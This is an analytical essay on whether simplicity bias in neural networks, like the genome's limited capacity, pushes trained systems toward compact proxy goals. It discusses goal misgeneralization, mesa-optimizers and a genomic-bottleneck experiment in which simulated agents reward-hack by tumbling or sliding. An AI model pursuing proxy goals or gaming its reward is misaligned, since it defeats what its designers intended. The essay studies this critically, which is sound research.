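# Simplicity bias in neural networks as a bottleneck-like pressure on learned goals

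## What a genome can carry, and the question this raises for trained networks

A genome can hold far less information than it would take to list a brain's connections, a mismatch called the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome holds on the order of 10^9 bits. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and listing the connections among them might take at least 10^15 bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold.

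Some writers on AI think this limit helps explain why people mostly do not set out to spread their genes, although natural selection favoured ancestors whose genes spread. Artificial neural networks have no genome, but their training seems to favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the same data, a tendency called simplicity bias. It is an open question whether this bias constrains what a network comes to pursue in the way a small genome may have constrained animal motives.

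Small animals do not face the same shortage. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 10^8 base pairs, which at two bits each could carry up to 2×10^8 bits. A table with one bit for every pair of its 302 neurons takes 302², or about 9×10^4, bits, and a few times more if it also records the strength of each connection. The genome could hold hundreds of copies of that table. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, adds that the worm's roughly 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) follow largely the same pattern in every individual of an inbred strain.

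For the whole human brain, Zador uses a different calculation. He counts 10^11 neurons with at least 10^3 synapses each, which gives at least 10^14 synapses. Specifying the target of one synapse among 10^11 candidates takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7×10^15 bits. The genome's 3×10^9 nucleotides hold at most about a gigabyte. Zador calls the gap at least six orders of magnitude, though his figures give a factor of about 460,000. Neither this discrepancy nor the more exact count of 3.2 billion base pairs in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) changes the conclusion that the genome is far too small to hold the list.

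The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than the human one, so Zador suspects that the small human genome may be an advantage. Even a lungfish-sized genome would be some ten thousand times too small to list a human brain's wiring. A genome can instead carry wiring rules. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

### Description length

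The rule and the list can describe the same grid, but the rule is far shorter. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a given coding scheme. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A single line of code prints it, so its description is very short. Another records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence, so the program is about as long as the sequence. A third has roughly four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern. Its description length falls in between, at about 7,200 bits by the standard formula from information theory.

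The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute this length for every object, so anyone measuring complexity has to use a substitute.

The choice of code matters too. A theorem guarantees that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. That constant is negligible for a very long sequence but can outweigh everything else for a short one, and Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little use with small samples. For example, anyone can build a language in which one particular record of coin tosses is a one-symbol command, which makes that record simple in that language. Goals are prone to this problem because they are usually short. "Bring me the slippers" takes a few words if the listener knows what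 slippers are, but the same request would take pages if the listener had only patches of light and dark to go on.

If we treat the genome as a description and the machinery of a growing embryo as the code for reading it, then whatever the genome fixes by itself, including anything about motives, has a description no longer than the genome. The rest of the detail in an adult brain has to come from experience and chance.

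### Gradient descent and the goals it produces

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, the loss, which in the plainest case, as *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* sets out, comes from comparing the network's output with the desired one. Gradient descent then asks of every weight: if this number rose slightly, would the loss go up or down, and how steeply? Each weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

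w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the size of the step. Back-propagation is the algorithm that works out the slopes. Part of its attraction, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, is that it prescribes weight changes that reduce the error. Training repeats the step a great many times on fresh batches of examples.

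This procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Zador gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a polynomial with five free parameters can pass through all four points and continue with 42. Similarly, large networks usually have many more weights than the data can determine. A forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, points to research suggesting that they nonetheless tend towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and asks whether this matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

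A family training a dog to fetch slippers can illustrate several terms for what a network pursues. The family's intended goal is for the dog to bring the slippers from wherever they are. The dog gets a biscuit each time it brings the slippers, and only then, so the training objective, the quantity that training increases, is the number of biscuits earned. Throughout training, though, the slippers are by the front door and nothing else is. The dog may well learn to fetch whatever is by the front door. That would be its learned goal, which is what its behaviour is directed at, including in situations unlike its training. It would also be a proxy goal, because it matches the intended goal throughout training but would lead the dog to fetch an umbrella if someone left one there.

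The family gave out the biscuits correctly. If they had rewarded the dog for bringing any object at all, the training objective would have been at fault, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification. The umbrella is a case of goal misgeneralization, which can happen even with a perfect objective. The same paper gives an example from a computer game. The agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but it learns to go to the end of the level, where the coin was during training.

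In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that a system misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. A dog that sits down bewildered in front of the umbrella has failed, but it has not misgeneralized its goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Shah and colleagues explain that misgeneralization can arise because two settings of the weights can both do well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on the model's inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards some solutions over others and include simplicity bias.

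### Fitness without fitness-seekers

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on relatives. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that natural selection means differences in reproduction that follow from differences in design, and that fitness should not be confused with the number of offspring an individual happens to have.

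People do not pursue fitness as such. So8res (2022), the user name of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that humans regularly trade it off against other things they value, and he hopes that this much is uncontroversial. Contraception is the stock example. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses chocolate: human taste suited a life of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and it goes on working in the same way in a world of cheap sweets. In the vocabulary of the slippers, fitness stands where the training objective stood, and sweetness is a proxy that has come apart from it. (Nothing stands in the place of the intended goal, since evolution has no designer.)

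*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is a shorthand, and technically wrong. On that view, humans had no target to miss. The observation about contraception would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about what happens when engineers choose an objective and train a system on it.

A more direct objection is that evolution and gradient descent work by different mechanisms. Zador points out that learning can alter synaptic connections directly, whereas evolution reaches them only through the genome, which encodes rules for wiring and does not directly control behaviour. Animals learn the rest during their lifetimes, and most of that learning dies with them. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly "optimizes each weight over each training example", as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*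 puts it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) concludes that the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness is no evidence at all about AI, because it arose from a two-level process that AI developers do not use.

Networks also have ample storage. One of the systems that Shah and colleagues tested was Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion weights. At 16 bits a weight, a common precision, Gopher's weights hold about 4.5×10^12 bits, some 700 times the raw capacity of the human genome, and training can change all of them. If anything keeps the description of a network's goal short, it must be the way training searches among the many weight settings that fit the data, not a lack of storage. Pope's argument removes the genome from the explanation, but it leaves open whether simplicity bias has some of the same effect as the genome's limited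 capacity.

### Two separate questions

People tend to conflate two questions about simplicity bias. The first is whether it limits the description length of the goals a network learns. The second is whether such a limit, if it exists, favours compact proxy goals over the goal the designers intended.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other, because a limit on length rules out goals that are too long, whether or not the designers intended them. The two questions are easy to confuse because "proxy" suggests something cruder and shorter than the intended goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that training could never produce a goal longer than 1,000 bits, and that in each case below the proxy and the intended goal fit the training data equally well.

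| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Effect of the 1,000-bit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bits | 300 bits | Only the proxy remains possible |
| 400 bits | 300 bits | Both remain possible; a further preference for shorter goals would favour the proxy |
| 200 bits | 600 bits | Both remain possible; a further preference for shorter goals would favour the intended goal |
| 800 bits | 1,500 bits | Only the intended goal remains possible |

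The same limit applies in every row. The outcome depends on the lengths of the two goals, which depend on how the network, in effect, encodes them. In the coin game, "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" are about equally short in English. For an agent that sees only coloured pixels, heading for the end of the level may well be shorter to encode, because it does not require telling a coin from anything else. An agent that already recognises coins for some other reason needs little more to encode the goal of collecting them.

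A tight limit could even help the designers. Zador suggests that the genome's small capacity acts as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a system from fitting chance patterns in its data, and may select for wiring rules that generalise well. A proxy that needs many special cases to track the intended goal requires bits for each one, and would be among the first things such a constraint removes.

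A system can also learn a proxy when no limit exists. A dog that has only ever seen slippers by the front door has no evidence to distinguish the two goals, and chance alone might determine which one it learns. So finding that a trained system pursues a proxy does not by itself show that it has a bottleneck.

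## How a small genome may have shaped what animals want

Natural selection changes how common different genes are in a population, and it influences what an animal wants only indirectly. Genes guide the growth of a brain with certain learning rules and reward circuitry, the innate systems that mark some experiences as good or bad and so steer learning. Particular wants then emerge as the animal learns from experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the same account of human reward functions, in which the genome starts the developmental programs that build reward circuits and experience then refines them.

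A gene variant that makes sweetness slightly more rewarding can spread if the children who carry it eat better than others. When a child finds a fig tree and eats from it, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led her there, and after a few visits she wants to go back to that tree. Selection acted only on the response to sugar, and no gene specifies the tree.

Motives can diverge from fitness at two steps. First, reward circuitry may respond to things that track fitness only roughly, such as sugar. The genome's size matters mainly for this mismatch. Second, what a person learns to want can differ from what their reward circuitry responds to. Most people would presumably refuse to press a button that drove their reward circuitry as hard as possible but killed a member of their family, because they have come to care about the relative and not about reward as such. Pope thinks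 that training a network is much more like this learning within a lifetime than like evolution.

### The information funnel of DNA

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain that mismatch partly by description length. They ask why a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, might have a proxy goal. Many more goals match the training objective during training than match it in all situations. Because so many proxies are available, they expect that in most cases several will have shorter descriptions than any goal that matches the training objective in all situations.

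How much shorter a goal's description can be depends on what the learner can find out through its senses. Early humans could taste food and feel pain, but they could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. For humans to aim at fitness, the genome would therefore have had to supply a complete model of DNA and of the factors that influence fitness. Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an information funnel because evolution's whole specification of the brain has to pass through it.

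The argument becomes clearer with a little notation. Let L(goal | experience) be the number of bits that the genome must supply for a goal when the animal's experience supplies the rest. For food this is small. A detector for sugar and a reward signal will do, and the child learns for herself what figs look like and where they grow. For fitness, experience had almost nothing to contribute, so

L(fitness | experience) ≈ L(fitness),

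and the genome would have had to carry the full description. It is the problem of asking for slippers when the listener has only patches of light and dark to go on.

Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate the size of this innate model, but the genome may have enough raw storage for it. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) put the human genome at about 700 megabytes and estimate that 49 megabytes would hold the text of about 80 average-length books. At that rate, the whole genome could hold more than 1,100 books, which is ample room for a genetics textbook. But a textbook is only useful to a reader who already knows the language. The genome would have to specify the growth of circuits that represent heredity and connect them to the circuits for seeing and planning, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

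Hubinger and colleagues note that the funnel has no counterpart in ordinary deep learning. They expect almost every training method to have some simplicity bias, but they treat this as a separate influence. They also suggest that a funnel might reappear if an outer learning process had to find a single policy for designing networks that could solve many different problems.

### Rival explanations

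The same paper offers another explanation, based on computing time. Suppose a child aimed only at spreading her genes. To see why she should avoid stubbing her toe, she would have to realise that the injury would slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. She would need similar reasoning for every meal and every friendship, and mistakes could leave her worse off than a child who simply disliked pain. Innate proxies make this reasoning unnecessary, as long as the link between proxy and fitness is fairly stable.

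Rewards for survival or reproduction would also arrive too late to teach an animal much, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in Asterisk. The animal would be dead or failing to mate by the time it had learned from them. Rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration arrive early and often, so a young animal can learn useful skills from them within its lifetime.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, think humans did not evolve to value inclusive genetic fitness because no early human had the concept. Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others, and nobody was more inclined than anyone else to value fitness. Turner supports this with an account of how values form, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. On this account, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it, while children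 easily come to value people and sweet food because they learn to recognise them early.

Pope regards the funnel argument as an earlier statement of his own point, but the two differ. In the funnel argument, a fitness goal took too much information to encode in the genome, whereas in Pope and Turner's account, no gene variant made people even slightly more likely to have the thought. Their account raises the question of why no such variant arose, since selection has produced eyes and other things that no distant ancestor had.

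A calculation in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) suggests an answer. It concerns a new trait that needs 40 bits of design information. An individual has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance, or about one in 10¹², of getting all 40 bits right by luck, so in a realistic population almost certainly nobody ever will. The trait therefore has to evolve in stages, for example ten stages of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the first 4 bits by chance, and that group needs roughly 130 generations to grow to half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, not counting the time for new variants to appear. This works only if every stage is useful on its own. A light-sensitive patch of skin is useful long before it becomes an eye, but it is hard to see how a tenth of a model of DNA would be useful. So the missing-concept explanation also depends on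 how long the concept's description is, though not on a shortage of room in the genome.

### Grandchildren

Early humans knew what grandchildren were, and that concept is fairly close to fitness. Critics of the missing-concept explanation argue that a person who cared above all about having many surviving grandchildren would have had far higher fitness than someone with the usual mixture of motives. But people may like the idea of a couple of grandchildren, while a hundred can seem worse than two, and comfort, curiosity and status usually matter more from day to day. If having the concept had been enough, the critics say, selection should have made grandchildren a dominant goal.

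This is a good objection, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mostly from introspection by people alive now, and the claim that single-minded grandparents would have done better among early humans is a guess. Someone who weighed every friendship by its effect on the number of grandchildren might have planned badly, or spent time on planning that others spent on finding food. In that case the variation existed, and selection worked against the single-minded people. Pope and Turner could accept this, since they need not deny that selection gave people some wish for grandchildren. But then the main obstacle to a grandchild goal would have been the difficulty of planning for it, which might also have blocked a fitness goal.

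Genes may also be unable to locate a learned concept in the brain. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner compares this to locating the concept of a tree inside a trained network. The concept of death probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes could not specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. If Turner is right, the same applies to the concept of grandchildren, however well early humans understood it.

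Genes might get around this by encoding a few compressed examples of what trees look like. The developing brain could then attach a circuit to whichever neurons responded most strongly to those examples, so the genes wouldn't need to specify where the neurons are. This is easier to imagine for trees than for an animal's own grandchildren, because they look much like the grandchildren of others.

Only the funnel argument clearly depends on a small genome. To see this, suppose that early humans had a genome a thousand times larger, but that they and their surroundings were otherwise the same.

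| What stood in the way of a fitness goal | Would the larger genome have helped? |
|---|---|
| An innate model of DNA and fitness takes too many bits | Yes, if room in the genome was the constraint |
| Working out how each action affects fitness takes too much computation | No |
| Rewards for survival and reproduction come too late to learn from | No |
| Nobody had the concept, so selection had no variation to act on | No |
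| Genes cannot locate learned concepts in the brain | Perhaps a little, by storing more examples |

These obstacles could all have been real at once, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between human motives and fitness is due to the genome's size. The gap might have been just as wide if space in the genome had not been limited.

### Capacity and the rate of selection

A larger genome would have helped only if selection could have filled it with useful information. Genome size limits how much information can be stored, but how much selection has stored depends on how fast it can add information and how long it has acted.

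Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a genetic constitution by how unlikely that constitution is to arise by chance. He found that information accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness lost as a better-adapted form of a gene replaces another. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals have gained about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he put at 500 million years ago. That is less than 2% of the human genome's maximum capacity of 6×10⁹ bits.

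Worden's limit is simpler to state. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, the information expressed in the species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by no more than about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

A pair with 16 offspring, of which two survive to breed, allows 3 bits per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post with the same calculation, gives roughly 1 bit for mammals and stresses that this is divided among all the gene variants under selection in the population. Worden supposes, for illustration, that brains received a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which would limit the design of any animal brain to about 10 million bits.

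Only a tiny part of that budget would be specific to humans. The rapid growth of the human brain took about 2 million years, or 100,000 generations at 20 years each. (Worden counts only 10,000, which would make a generation 200 years long.) At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added about 10,000 bits of brain design, about as much information as 200 words of plain text. An innate theory of heredity would have had to fit within those 10,000 bits, along with every other new feature of the human brain.

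These low limits are in dispute. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Individuals in a random population differ from the average by about √G good bits. If only the fitter half breeds, the average rises by about √G bits per generation, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸, and the reshuffling of genes between parents restores the spread. Worden, defending his own earlier result, replies that fitness does not add up this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing, and a nerve circuit fails if its cells connect to the wrong targets.

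A more general result came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from what chance and mutation alone would produce. They prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k · N · C,

where N now stands for the size of the population, C measures how much relative fitness varies within it, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents and 1 for asexual reproduction. Kimura's and Worden's limits lack the factor N. Selection can approach the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each site in the genome. Strong selection makes a gene variant spread fast, but much of its cost goes into the speed and not into the final outcome.

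With an effective population of 10,000 and C at 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 6×10⁸ bits, a tenth of the maximum the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues say that gains on this scale probably did not happen, because some selection was strong and some reversed earlier changes. Their proof still shows that one bit per generation is not a universal limit.

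The faster rate may not have helped much in evolving a fitness goal, though. Weak selection at thousands of sites suits a graded trait, such as how rewarding sugar tastes. An innate model of DNA would be closer to the cases that Worden describes, because its parts would be of little use without one another.

Counting the bits that a genome uses is no easier. At least 7% of the human sequence is under purifying selection, which means small changes there tend to reduce fitness. Counting two bits for each such site gives the 49 megabytes mentioned earlier, about 4×10⁸ bits. Peck and Waxman show why this method is unreliable. In one standard model, each site's effect depends on every other site. Starting from a random genome of 5 million sites, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial changes, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Every site is then under purifying selection,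 so the method gives 10 million bits, even though selection has left almost all of the sequence unchanged.

If selection adds useful information slowly, each extra bit of a motive requires some loss of survival or reproduction, even in a genome with plenty of unused room. This could keep innate motives short, much as a small genome would.

### How much the genome specifies about motives

Innate motives may not have short descriptions. Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, and in Asterisk he presents a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and starts with little built-in knowledge, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly innate. The steering subsystem provides reflexes and the signals that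 train the rest of the brain. It also processes sensory input separately, so the superior colliculus can detect motion, faces and threats before the learning subsystem has learned to recognize faces.

The signals differ between species. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, young squirrels attend to acorns, and many young birds learn to follow their parents. Humans have signals for bonding and imitation, among many others.

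Byrnes also suggests how fixed signals could come to respond to learned concepts. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, but no innate circuit represents scientists. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. It keeps the inputs that help it predict, say, a flinch or a laugh, and the others fade. This is how a baby who laughs at tickling and peekaboo could grow into an adult who laughs at a joke about taxes. If Byrnes is right, Turner's obstacle is less serious than it looks, because genes do not need to encode where a concept will form for learning to connect it to the innate signal.

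Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors, each with its own innate signal. Some evidence fits this. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own part of a brain centre for learning associations. But a variety of cell types is only indirect evidence for a variety of rewards, and Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* says researchers understand food reward fairly well but know much less about the innate basis of affection and parental care.

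According to a guess in a comment on the post *The heritability of human values*, describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 3,000 lines come to about a million bits. That would be a tenth of Worden's ceiling for the whole design of a brain, and less than a five-thousandth of what the genome could store. The figure is very loose, partly because a line of pseudocode can use a word like "face" for something that takes many bits to detect.

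By this guess, innate motives are more compact than adult ones, but they may not be more compact than the goal of fitness. If pressure to save bits had been the main influence on innate motives, a few general drives would be more likely than hundreds of separate signals for sticks, faces, play and laughter. Innate senses can detect the triggers for all these signals, and the signals arrive early enough to guide learning. The funnel argument explains well why the triggers are detectable, but it explains less about why the signals arrive early or why there are so many.

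## What happened when networks were given an artificial genome

Researchers can test the effect of a small genome on a neural network by encoding its weights in a small artificial genome and comparing it with a network trained in the usual way. They cannot rerun human evolution with a larger genome to see whether people's motives would differ. Shuvaev and colleagues ran the network experiment on image classifiers, two video games and a simulated running animal. Their result most relevant to goals comes from the running animal, from which they conclude that compression discourages reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend.

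### How the algorithm works

The system has two parts. A task network does the actual work, such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller network, the generator, produces the task network's weights and so plays the part of the genome. (Each layer of the task network has its own generator, but it is simpler to treat them as one.)

Every neuron in the task network has a binary label. For the digits, the images are 28 by 28 pixels, so the task network has 784 input neurons, 800 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons, one for each digit. Each label is 10 bits long. For an input neuron, five bits give the pixel's column and five give its row, in a code where neighbouring positions have similar labels. The generator takes the labels of two connected neurons, 20 bits, and outputs the weight between them. Running it on every connected pair sets all the task network's weights.

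The generator has no separate entry for each pair of neurons, so it has to rely on rules, such as giving similar connections to neighbouring pixels. It also grows slowly as the task network gets larger. Labelling N neurons takes log₂N bits per label, so doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label. Shuvaev and colleagues compare the bits to the molecular tags that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets, though they don't intend the generator as a realistic model of development.

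Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the task network briefly on its task by gradient descent. For the digits, this means 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
2. Train the generator to reproduce the task network's new weights. Each training example is a pair of labels, and the right answer is the weight between those two neurons.
3. Replace the task network's weights with the generator's approximation of them, and go back to step 1.

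The image experiments ran for 500 rounds. The generator is too small to copy the weights exactly, so each round loses some detail. Over many rounds, the task network should settle on weights that perform well and survive the copying.

Shuvaev and colleagues write the overall aim as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γ·H(G),

where G stands for the genome, meaning the generator's own weights. E₀(G) is the task network's error when it has only the weights that the generator gave it, before any training of its own. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how much each unit of information counts against it.

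The first term ignores later learning because a newborn animal has to survive before it has learned much. In a simple model of this, the probability p(t) that an animal is still alive at time t changes according to

p(t+1) = p(t)·[1 − α(1 − c(t))],

where c(t) is the share of its responses that are correct and α is how much mistakes matter. Suppose α is 0.1. A newborn that gets 94% of digits right then has a 99.4% chance of surviving each step, and one that guesses among the ten digits has a 91% chance. The model does not explain why mammals are born helpless, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge.

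For the second term, they use the number of weights in the generator as a stand-in for information. A generator with 1,973 weights had a 6% error on the digits, and one with 613 weights had a 21% error. The larger one therefore has the lower J if γ is below about 0.00011 per weight. They never had to choose γ, because they fixed the generator's size in advance and minimized the error at that size.

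### Images and video games

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and the colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as airplanes and cats. BeamRider is a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships.

| Task | Weights in the task network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an uncompressed network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
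| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to fully trained | – |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either set of images. To test whether the genome encoded more than a typical spread of weights, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights in the MNIST network, keeping their values but changing their positions. Accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had encoded where each weight belongs. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster once training began, which suggests that the spread of the weights was useful by itself.

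A genome that helped with one task did not always help with another. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing instead of handwritten digits. Networks that began with a genome for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that began with random weights. In a 2022 preprint of the same work, Shuvaev and colleagues report the same failure when they carried the weights over without compression, and also in the opposite direction, from clothing to digits. Compression therefore neither caused nor prevented the failure.

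Transfer worked better from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Starting from an uncompressed CIFAR-10 network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. A compressed network did equally well, although its genome held only about a hundredth as many numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, against 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers hold features specific to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

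These results fit the idea that a bottleneck keeps general features and loses some task-specific detail. But the effect is not reliable, since the preprint shows no significant difference between compressed and uncompressed transfer in the reverse direction, from house numbers to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 itself, compressed networks had a head start but from that point learned no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same accuracy.

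In the game BeamRider, networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens actions that lead to reward. A network built from the genome started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one, and starting scores stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar in SpaceInvaders. A small genome can evidently hold a lot of skill, but we can't tell from either game what a network pursues when there are several ways to earn the same reward.

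### HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is a simulated animal with six joints that the task network controls. At each moment the network receives 17 numbers describing the positions, angles and velocities of the body, and outputs a twisting force for each joint. The reward goes up with forward speed and down with the force used. The task network has only 6,092 weights.

Before training, the body flailed and stayed roughly in place. After several thousand episodes of ordinary training, some agents ran normally, but more often they tumbled along on their heads or flipped over and slid on their backs. One agent occasionally slid on its chin. These methods often earned about as much reward as running, and Shuvaev and colleagues describe them as reward hacking and a form of overfitting.

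Agents that started from a 4.9-fold compressed genome ran conventionally in their first episode and scored close to the maximum that training achieved. They did not start tumbling or flipping with further training.

Shuvaev and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%. All the agents did badly at first, including those with a compressed start. The compressed ones improved within several hundred episodes, while fully trained uncompressed agents that kept their weights improved much more slowly. The researchers' explanation is that tumbling and sliding work poorly in heavier gravity, so an agent that relies on them has to unlearn them first.

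If this is right, a limit on description length favoured the behaviour the designers preferred. The limit would also have had an effect that ordinary training did not, because the uncompressed agents tumbled despite any simplicity bias in gradient descent.

### Did compression cause the change?

The published learning curves for HalfCheetah come from four training runs. That could be enough to show an effect of compression if tumbling is common without it. If an uncompressed agent had a one-in-three chance of learning to run conventionally and compression made no difference, four independent compressed agents would all learn to do so about once in 81 tries. If the chance were one in two, it would happen once in 16. The main text says that uncompressed agents "typically" used odd gaits, but it gives no count for either group and does not explain how the gaits were classified.

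The runs also have to be independent, and runs whose agents start from the same genome are not, because those agents inherit the same gait. If a genome happened to form around an agent with a normal gait, every agent grown from it would have a normal gait too. Shuvaev and colleagues plot results for several individual genomes but do not say whether each of the four runs had its own genome.

The main text and methods also don't explain how the researchers chose the compressed genomes. They may have used every genome they trained, or only those that scored best. If running scores even slightly higher than sliding, keeping only the best genomes could have removed the odd gaits even without compression. Selecting the best uncompressed agents might also have left only runners.

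Even if the researchers discarded nothing, the algorithm would filter out some gaits. Every round replaces the trained weights with an approximation, which changes them slightly. A gait that depends on very exact weights would fail, so the process favors gaits that tolerate small changes. Running on two legs may well tolerate them better than balancing on the head, but it need not have a shorter description.

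Adding random noise to an uncompressed network's weights in each round, as large as the generator's copying errors, could separate the two explanations. If tumbling disappeared, the cause would be the disturbance and not the size of the genome. A second test could use a generator large enough to copy the weights almost perfectly, which would keep the repeated rounds of training but remove the bottleneck. The main text reports neither test.

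The compression was also much milder than the human genome's. A 4.9-fold reduction leaves about 1,240 numbers, or about 40,000 bits if each number takes 32 bits. Sliding on the back may take more than 40,000 bits to encode and running fewer, but nobody has measured either.

Researchers could measure this fairly directly by taking one agent that tumbles and one that runs, compressing each separately, and finding the smallest genome that preserves most of its reward. They could also record how often agents tumble at many levels of compression. Shuvaev and colleagues tested several levels and found that starting reward fell only modestly as the genome shrank, but the main text does not report the gait at each level. A steady decline in tumbling as genomes shrink would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between no compression and one mild level.

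The gravity experiment doesn't establish that gait explains the faster adaptation, because a compressed start might speed up learning for other reasons. The shuffled MNIST network learned faster than usual even though it began with no ability to recognise digits, so generated weights may just be easier to retrain. Some uncompressed agents did learn to run conventionally, and a further test could compare them with the tumblers in heavier gravity. If the conventional runners adapted as quickly as the compressed agents, gait would be the likely explanation.

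### A different goal or a different method?

Suppose, despite all this, that compression really did eliminate tumbling and sliding. It still wouldn't follow that it changed what the agents pursued.

An agent that slides forward on its back still earns reward, because the reward is mostly for forward speed. If the designers wanted speed, sliding is an unusual way to pursue the intended goal. If they wanted an animal that runs on its legs, they trained it on the wrong objective, as if the family in the earlier example had given the dog a biscuit for bringing any object. Neither case is goal misgeneralization. The uncompressed agents' failure in heavier gravity isn't either, and is closer to the dog sitting down bewildered than to the dog fetching the umbrella. Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to keep its abilities, and these agents mostly lost their ability to move well.

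HalfCheetah also gives the network very little else to pursue. All 17 of the network's inputs describe its own body, and its environment has no objects such as coins or doors. An experiment on learned goals would need at least two goals that earn the same reward in training but require different behavior afterwards, as in the coin game or in mazes where the target is always in the same corner. Researchers could then vary the size of the genome and see which goal the agents pursued. The software package torchGB already applies the genomic bottleneck to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so the experiment would not require a new algorithm.

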